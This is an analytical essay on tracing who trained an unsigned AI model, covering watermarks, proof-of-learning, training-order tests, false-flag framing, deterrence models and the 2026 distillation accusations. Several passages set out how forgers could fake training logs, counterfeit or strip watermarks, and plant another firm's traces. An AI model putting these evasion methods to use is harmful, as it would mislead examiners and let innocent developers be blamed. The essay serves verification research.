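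Russinovich and colleagues settle competing ownership claims by checking whose mark appears in the earliest public version. Suppose one company publishes a model, a second adds its own mark while adapting it, and a third adapts the result. The first two companies can both find their marks in the third company's model, but the first can also find its mark in the second's version, which shows that the first company's mark came earlier. This procedure establishes who owned the original weights but does not identify the third company, which is the one an examiner of an unsigned model wants to find.

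Liu and colleagues list three ways other researchers have forged marks: recovering an existing mark and claiming it, adding a new one to somebody else's model, and finding inputs in a finished model that behave like a planted mark. Dated commitments defeat all three, because the forger has to start from the finished model and so always has the later date. But these forgeries are attempts to take credit for a model. In a false flag, the forger wants the examiner to find Company A's own mark, which is genuine and has the earliest date.

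Opening a commitment also makes its secret questions public. Anybody can then train another model to give the right answers, so the developer can't use those questions as proof again. An examiner in the Chain & Hash scheme needs the whole list of questions to check any answer, so a developer that expects more than one dispute should plant several separate lists and commit to each.

Marks in a model's outputs can spread to other models without any transfer of weights, and the test based on altered replies relies on this. The owner changes a small share of the answers it sends to customers, and a customer who trains a model on them may teach it the changes. Liu and colleagues' thresholds suggest that this happens. The original model reproduced none of the altered answers, but even the least affected model trained on its replies reproduced 76% and 82% of them on two general picture collections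 and 45% on faces. But the trained models started from the original's weights, so a student model that started from different weights might learn fewer of the changes.

A text watermark can spread in much the same way. One common design uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word and makes the model slightly favour one half. If a share $s$ of $n$ words comes from the favoured halves, the text differs from unmarked text by about

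$$z=2(s-0.5)\sqrt{n}$$

standard deviations. With $s$ at 60%, 400 words are enough to reach $z=4$, which would rarely happen by accident. Suppose a student model trains on this text mixed with nine times as much ordinary text, and learns a proportionally weaker preference of 51%. The key holder then needs 40,000 words to reach the same $z$, which is still easy to get from a model that answers queries.

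Such a result would be good evidence that text from Company A's model had reached the student. But, like a match in prose style, it couldn't show whether the text arrived through distillation or contamination, or who had trained the student. A forger might also be able to counterfeit the watermark without the key, by training a model on enough watermarked text.

Further training often destroys watermarks inherited from a base model, according to work cited in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Someone who further trains Company A's model could remove its watermark this way, so a missing watermark wouldn't rule out Company A's model as a source.

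### Proving that training took place

A developer that trained a model has records that someone with only the finished weights lacks, such as the random starting weights, hundreds of intermediate versions and the order of the data. Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, uses these records as evidence. The developer saves the model at intervals, along with the data it used in between. A verifier then repeats some of the training and checks whether it leads from one saved version to the next.

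According to Liu and colleagues, proof-of-learning has several problems as a way of settling ownership. It works only if the disputed model is identical to the one in the log, so a thief can escape it by making small changes. Its inventors also claimed only that forging a log would cost at least as much as honest training, which might not deter a forger with a large budget. Other researchers later undermined even that claim by constructing logs that passed the check at lower cost than honest training, as *SciCheck* (2026) also reports.

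The weights also don't determine which data produced them. In a basic training step, each example pulls a weight in some direction, and the weight moves by the average. Two examples with pulls of 2 and 4 move it by

$$\frac{2+4}{2}=3$$

and so do two different examples that each have a pull of 3. A verifier who repeats the step with either pair gets the same new weight. Matching billions of weights at once is much harder, but if the verifier has to allow for small numerical differences between machines, a forger needs only an approximate match. A log may therefore be consistent with the weights and still misstate the data.

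Proof-of-training-data addresses this by testing each saved version of the model on the data that the developer claims to have used just before saving it. The model should do unusually well on that data, because language models temporarily predict recently seen text better. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that this method is poor at detecting undeclared additions. A developer that had secretly trained on Company A's outputs could leave them out and report the rest of its data truthfully.

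Verifiers can make cheating harder by demanding a commitment before they choose what to check. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer publishes a hash covering its saved versions, and the random draw of the stretches to repeat comes afterwards. If a log contains $m$ false steps and the verifier independently checks each step with probability $p$, the chance of missing them all is

$$(1-p)^m$$

When the verifier checks 1% of steps, it misses a single false step 99% of the time, but if there are 460 false steps, the chance of missing them all is only about 1%.

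Liu and Sharma's own system applies the same principle during training. After every step it records short summaries of the weights and the data in a signed chain, and it occasionally repeats a step to check the result. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In their experiments, repeating 1% of the steps almost always detected data changes large enough to corrupt a model. The verifier needs the starting state and the finished certificate, and also needs the training data to confirm exactly what the developer used.

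The low overhead depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't imitate, copy or alter this program undetected. The assumption is plausible for most academics submitting results to a public leaderboard, but less so for a well-funded laboratory or a state.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't need this assumption. These cryptographic proofs show a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them. But *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove than a single use of a model, because the proof must also cover the corrections to the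 weights and the random selection of data. Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights, but large language models have thousands of times as many.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a developer can gather evidence that another model derives from its own with no special preparation beyond recording the order in which its model saw the training data. Developers normally shuffle training text at random. Because a model remembers later text slightly better, a derivative of Company A's model should also predict the later parts of Company A's data slightly better than the earlier parts. A model with no connection to that training run should not show this pattern, even if it trained on the same text in a different order.

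The test measures the correlation $\rho$ between a passage's position in the training order and the probability the suspect's model assigns it. The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but the number of passages, $n$, can be huge. For unrelated models, $\rho\sqrt{n}$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution. A correlation of 0.01 over a million passages gives a value of 10, which is practically impossible by chance.

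Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 derivatives of two open-weight model families, Pythia and OLMo, for a correlation with the order of the training data. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would produce a correlation that strong less than once in 100 million times. They could still detect the order of one OLMo model's first pass through the data after it had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although this took 256 million tokens of queries.

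The test also exposed a mistake in the documentation of one Pythia model, which researchers commonly use to study training. According to its documentation, the model was trained on a version of its data with the duplicates removed, but the order of the data strongly suggests that it was trained on the original version. This is a good sign for examiners, because the test can contradict a developer's own records.

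The verifier needs at least part of Company A's training data in its original order, which developers may not want to reveal. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a portion, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test works best if the suspect's service reveals the probability of each token, but the verifier can also estimate these probabilities from ordinary replies. The verifier can also work from text alone. A few hundred tokens can be enough if Company A retrains several copies of its model on reshuffled data from the end of training, but that is expensive for a large model.

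The calculation assumes that Company A reports the order truthfully. If Company A invented the order after querying the suspect's model, it could create the correlation by putting the passages that the model predicts best at the end. A dated commitment to the order, made before the suspect's model appeared, would prevent this. The commitment would not stop a forger who built on Company A's published weights, because the forger's model really would descend from Company A's.

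### Authentic records under another name

Most of this research is about people who want credit for training they didn't do. A developer planting a false flag, by contrast, did train the model, so its log is authentic and would pass any of these checks. To frame Company A, it could put Company A's name on the log and leak it. An examiner who repeated the training would confirm that the process recorded in the log produced the weights, and might wrongly conclude that Company A did the training.

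Linking the log to Company A requires separate evidence, such as a digital signature made with a key that only Company A holds, or a commitment that Company A published during training. Without either, the name on a leaked log is no better evidence than the name on a model card. If Company A never trained the model, it has no training records to show, but a guilty company could also claim to have none. To clear itself, Company A would have to account for what all its computers were doing at the time.

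States could agree to keep records of that kind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data centre operators hand over the full record of a training run, so that a data centre both sides trust can repeat parts of the run. Chips could also occasionally save a signed snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a hash of it, and an inspector could then check whether the declared training run explains the snapshots. This would link a model to particular machines, and so to their operators, which none of the tests on a finished model can do. Logging on chips would cover only the chips that inspectors know about, and the report estimates that it is one to five years away.

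## Theory: how false evidence could protect a secret programme

A state that secretly trained a powerful model in breach of an agreement would risk exposure if the model leaked, or if foreign investigators caught the state's agents using it. The state could plant false evidence that another developer made the model. This evidence wouldn't have to convince everyone, because enough doubt might stop other governments from acting.

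### Deception and deniability

A state has plausible deniability when the evidence visible to others would let a reasonable person accept its denial. Poznansky (2022), in *Revisiting plausible deniability*, calls this the defining characteristic of covert action but a slippery concept, and examines its two main variants. In the first, which he calls the state model, a state tries to disclaim an operation it sponsored. In the second, a head of government may want to deny having known about an operation, even after the state's part in it comes out.

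A forgery must survive expert inspection to deceive an examiner, but it can preserve deniability even after the examiner exposes it, because other people decide how to respond. The examiner's best evidence may be an intercepted call that never reaches a court because a government refuses to publish it. An ally reluctant to impose sanctions can cite a disputed tokenizer match as a reason to wait. Researchers exposed the forged header in Olympic Destroyer within about a month, but American prosecutors took another two and a half years to announce charges. The forgery was surely only one reason for the delay.

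Doubt is especially useful against a group that must agree unanimously. If five governments must all vote for sanctions, and the evidence has an independent 90% chance of convincing each one, all five will vote in favour only 59% of the time. Governments consult each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but the state still needs to create doubt in only the most reluctant one.

Some historians doubt that deniability was ever very plausible. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that modern technology, the media, special forces and private military companies have made it even less credible. They argue that leaders now embrace "implausible deniability" and the ambiguity that comes with it, and they redefine covert action as unacknowledged interference in the affairs of others. According to a summary in Chicago Policy Review's *Misperceptions of Covert Action*,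 rival states often knew about each other's operations and tacitly agreed not to publicise them.

A denial that nobody believes can still help, because it lets the other side avoid a fight it doesn't want. IGCC's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* gives the example of Russia's denial of responsibility for the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, which were meant to extract concessions. A denial may also soften the response. Peace Research Center Prague's *Research on gray-zone conflicts* describes survey experiments on 735 American military cadets, from which Lauren Sukin and Kathryn Hedgecock concluded that deniability makes escalation more likely but less intense. Cadets don't decide how governments respond, so this evidence is only suggestive.

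If Cormac and Aldrich are right, a false flag has a drawback that concealment lacks. A rival that privately knows who made an unsigned model may be content to say nothing, but if false evidence points to Company A, that company has a strong reason to object publicly.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An unsigned model appears and an examiner considers three explanations: Company A made it, Company A's traces got into it by accident, or someone planted them. "Accident" includes the innocent reuse of a published tokenizer. For simplicity, the example leaves out licensees, and thieves who weren't trying to frame anybody.

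| | Company A made it | Accident | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the model names Company A | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the tokenizer matches | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability after both signs appear | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Chance that Company A's secret mark is present | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Probability after the mark also appears | 0.997 | 0.00003 | 0.0025 |

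To get the fourth row, the examiner multiplies the first three numbers in each column, which gives 0.4275, 0.01 and 0.0855, and divides each product by the sum of the three products. The name and the tokenizer nearly rule out accident. But Company A is still five times as likely as a forger, as it was at the start, because the two signs together are equally probable under either explanation.

The fourth row therefore depends heavily on what the examiner believed at the start. Suppose an ally of the guilty state accepts every measurement but starts by giving Company A and a forger a 30% chance each. After seeing both signs, the ally gives each a 49% chance. More clues of this kind would never make the ally and the examiner agree.

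The calculation also treats the two signs as independent, which is probably wrong. A developer who borrows Company A's tokenizer may well train on text from Company A's models too. If an innocent model with a matching tokenizer names Company A 60% of the time instead of 25%, the probability of accident rises from 2% to 4.5%. This error hardly matters here, but it would with a longer list of overlapping clues.

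Now suppose Company A had published a commitment to a secret mark, and the examiner tests for that mark. If the mark is present, the probability that Company A made the model rises to 99.7%, because a forger without the secret would rarely reproduce the mark. If it is absent, the probabilities are about 47% for Company A, 47% for a forger and 6% for accident.

All this assumes that the secret stayed secret. A forger who had stolen it could train the mark into the model, so the mark might be present 80% of the time under forgery too. Company A's probability would then be 83% and the forger's 17%, practically the same as before the test. If the examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a forger would have had the secret, the chance of a mark under forgery is

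$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.089$$

and the probability of forgery comes out at 2.2%, about nine times as high as in the table. So the strength of the mark as evidence depends on how well Company A guarded it. A guilty Company A would naturally claim a theft. A report of a break-in that it filed before anyone had seen the unsigned model would deserve more weight than one it filed afterwards.

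### When to blame a suspect

An examiner who is 82% sure of the culprit still has to decide whether to say so. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this decision as a game between an attacker and a victim. The victim's best response depends on how vulnerable the attacker is to blame, how much the victim knows, what each outcome is worth, and what each side believes about the other. Under some conditions, it is rational for the victim to tolerate the attack.

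A simpler calculation shows part of the reasoning. Let $p$ be the probability that the suspect is guilty, $G$ the gain from blaming a guilty party and $L$ the loss from blaming an innocent one. Blame is worthwhile if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a wrong accusation does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 80%. The examiner in the example would just reach it, but the sceptical ally would not. Robert Axelrod, who helped to develop the published model, tells R&D World that public blame can be a mistake because the attacker may not be vulnerable. In the simple version, a less vulnerable attacker makes $G$ smaller. If $G$ halves, the threshold rises to 89%, so the examiner should keep quiet.

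Edwards and colleagues also consider how an accident or a mischievous third party could undermine peace between two states. A false flag could do that by giving a victim good reason to blame the wrong state.

Most real cases have more than one suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several possible attackers and one defender. The defender sees a noisy signal of who attacked and can retaliate against one or more suspects, but wants to hit only the guilty one.

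Suppose there are two suspects, X and Y. Each has a 10% chance of attacking in a given month, and the signal names the right attacker 80% of the time. When the signal names X, X is guilty with a probability of 80%. Then Y becomes more aggressive and attacks with a probability of 30%. If the signal names X again, the probability that X is guilty is now only

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}\approx 57\%$$

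A defender who requires 80% certainty will no longer retaliate against X, so X also has reason to attack more often, and its extra attacks make Y a less likely suspect. Baliga and colleagues call this a strategic complementarity, meaning that each attacker's aggression encourages the others'.

Reputation can affect who people think made an unsigned model in the same way. Many people took Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha for DeepSeek's work partly because they were expecting a DeepSeek release. If examiners came to assume that any unsigned model resembling Claude was Chinese, a developer elsewhere could distil Claude with less risk. A forger would also find it easiest to frame a company that people already suspected.

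Baliga and colleagues find that better attribution can weaken deterrence if the defender detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or pursues too much certainty. The worked example shows how. With an 80% threshold, the examiner would blame Company A after seeing the name and the tokenizer. If the examiner waits for the test of the secret mark, Company A escapes blame 20% of the time if it is guilty, and 99% of the time if it was framed and the secret is safe. The test is probably worth doing if forgery is a serious possibility, but if forgery is very rare, it would mostly help the guilty.

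The defender also does better by committing to a response in advance, though that response need not be harsher after every signal. An earlier article on cyberattacks, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin is clear and restraint when it isn't. In its example, thieves steal the plans for a fighter jet from an American contractor. The intrusion seems to come from China, but other states could easily have made it look that way.

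### The distillation accusations of 2026

For much of 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. These disputes show what evidence accusers use when the stakes are high, and how the accused respond. They are not false flags, because nobody disputes which companies developed the models in question.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accuses MiniMax of distilling Claude through over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot through over 3.4 million and DeepSeek through over 150,000, about 1% of the total. Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, the data attached to requests, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It doesn't rely on the style of the accused companies' models or the names those models give themselves.

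The evidence linking the traffic to each company varies in strength. Accounts that Anthropic links to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anyone could copy a public profile, so that match alone would be weak protection against framing, but a forger would also have had to pay for millions of exchanges. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Almost half of the suspected traffic also switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but many customers would want the newest model's answers, so the switch does little to identify who sent the traffic.

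Anthropic says the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Outsiders can't tell how Anthropic separated the two, so they can't check the totals.

Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Fortune* that the accusation came amid a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The White House took up the issue in April, when its official Michael Kratsios claimed that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

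On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, numbered AA26-251A, on what its title calls "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" by Chinese companies. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They also list the American models each company supposedly used. For example, they say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

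One of the agencies' claims doesn't fit the public release dates. They say that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the 12 include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later updates, or the agencies may have described the period loosely. The agencies should explain the discrepancy, though it doesn't refute the main accusation.

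The advisory's warning signs are also found in accounts and traffic. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they include uninterrupted use around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and coordinated activity across accounts. These signs can reveal automated copying, but they don't identify the copier without payment records, addresses or similar evidence.

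The advisory also accuses MiniMax of inserting instructions into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make it act as a MiniMax product. If MiniMax trained its models on the resulting text, fewer of the training answers would have mentioned Claude. An examiner who counted mentions of Claude might then underestimate how much MiniMax had copied.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. As translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the accusation baseless, but also described distillation as a normal, neutral technique that American companies have used on Chinese models. At least Nvidia has done so, but it used Alibaba's openly available Qwen models, while the American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Because the ministry both denied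 the accusation and defended the practice, other governments can accept whichever response they find more convenient. This is closer to Cormac and Aldrich's account of ambiguity than to a claim that somebody framed the Chinese companies.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objects that the advisory provided no evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that the advisory gave more details than earlier accusations. Both can be right, because outsiders can't verify a detailed list of models unless they can see the records behind it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, as The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are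 ‘groundless’* reports.

The October reports revealed even less of their evidence. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* says that DeepSeek and Moonshot drew on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A Reuters summary in NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* names the resulting models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and a 17 October update of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and attributes the claim to unnamed people with direct knowledge. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, which left enough time to collect its answers and train on them but doesn't show that either company did.

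IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the Astra claims. OpenAI had said on 30 September that it had disrupted a separate campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. That may be true, but a company that measures only the copying it detects would report the same fall if copiers had become better at hiding.

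An independent auditor could settle much of this without publishing customers' private messages. The auditor could check a random sample of the suspicious accounts, compare payment records, and examine how the accuser had excluded the resellers' other customers. The accused companies could show the same auditor where their training data came from. Refusing wouldn't prove guilt, since companies have ordinary reasons to keep that information private.

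Anthropic also says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If Anthropic had published a commitment to that finding at the time, as Xi advises examiners to do, outsiders could now confirm the date.

The advisory's countermeasures could provide another test. It advises providers to alter the answers they send to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security mentions stylistic inconsistencies as one option. This would make the student's prose less reliable evidence of which model was its teacher. But if a provider committed to the alterations beforehand, an auditor could look for them as planted marks in the suspect's next open-weight model.

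### Inspectors who can look beyond the model

Suppose that State B breaks an agreement it signed to limit the training of large models. One of the models it trained then leaks, unsigned but with Company A's name, tokenizer and style. These traces may cast doubt on who made the model, but they don't explain State B's chips, electricity use or what its engineers have been doing.

A rough estimate of the computing needed to train a model is six operations for each weight and each token of text. A model that uses 500 billion weights on every token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about

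$$6 \times (5\times10^{11}) \times (3\times10^{13}) = 9\times10^{25}$$

operations. If one chip usefully performs $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, 20,000 chips would need about 130 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 28 megawatts, as much as a town of more than 20,000 homes.

Evidence of that kind can separate State B from Company A, which the name and tokenizer could not do. In the worked example, a forger was one fifth as likely as Company A after the first two signs. Suppose that inspectors then find an undeclared data centre of the right size in State B, and that such a find is 50 times as probable if State B made the model as if Company A did. The odds become

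$$\frac{1}{5}\times 50 = 10$$

to 1 against State B, so its disguise has failed even though every planted trace is still in place. State B could claim that the data centre was doing something else. If operators had to hand over records of their training runs, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes, inspectors could test that claim.

People are another source of evidence. If 200 people know about the programme and each has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one talks that year is about 87%. A false flag gives them more to reveal, because somebody has to choose whom to frame and prepare the data that teaches the model the wrong name. State B might explain a secret training run as a misunderstanding of the rules, but it could hardly explain that data the same way.

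The strongest reason to doubt all this reassurance is that a small distilled model leaves few such traces. A developer who further trains a published model of 8 billion weights on a million answers of 1,000 tokens each needs only

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 10^{9} = 4.8\times10^{19}$$

operations, or about 33 hours on one of those chips. For a model of 100 billion weights and ten times as much text, 100 chips would need less than two days. No inspector would notice that in an electricity bill, and ten people could do the work, with only about a 10% chance that any of them talks within a year.

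Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction* quotes the advisory's view that distillation reduces the need for computing power, electricity and basic research. Anthropic says that copying at scale still requires advanced chips. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it has long supported export controls on chips, but the two claims are compatible. The six accused companies train large models and run big services, and their alleged campaigns needed far more computing power than the small examples above.

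Distilling a private model also leaves evidence with the provider that runs it. To collect ten billion tokens from Claude, State B would need accounts and payments that Anthropic might trace. State B could avoid this by running an open-weight teacher on its own chips, but it would then be copying a model that anyone can download.

How much a disguise helps therefore depends partly on what the agreement forbids. If it limits only the computing used in training, a small distilled model may be legal, in which case State B has no reason to hide it. If it forbids certain abilities, or any distillation of restricted models, State B could break it with very little equipment. Inspectors would then have to rely much more on evidence from the model itself, so a false flag would be most useful. But small student models gained little ability in some of the experiments by Rawat and colleagues, so it isn't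 clear how many dangerous models would be both capable enough to break such a rule and small enough to train in secret.

### When the wrong party gets the blame

If the disguise works, Company A could lose customers, licences or access to chips, and its government could face sanctions. Upstage could answer its accuser with training records, but Company A has none for a model it never made. It might have to open its data centres and private models to inspectors, some of whom may work for its competitors' governments, and a forger might want that to happen.

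Wrong accusations also give other states less reason to obey the agreement. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of being punished if it cheats, and a 20% chance even if it complies, because somebody may frame it. Compliance lowers its risk by only 40 percentage points. If inspectors named nobody in doubtful cases, and were still as likely to catch a real cheat, compliance would lower the risk by 60 points. This is why Baliga and colleagues find that a defender can strengthen deterrence by replacing misidentification with non-detection, even though more attacks go unexplained.

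An agreement could limit the damage by letting a model's name, tokenizer and prose justify only a confidential inspection. Penalties would require evidence from outside the model, such as computing records or testimony, and the accused would have a chance to answer it. A successful forger could still get Company A inspected, but would find it much harder to get Company A punished. However, State B could sometimes escape punishment for a small distilled model, because there might be no outside evidence.
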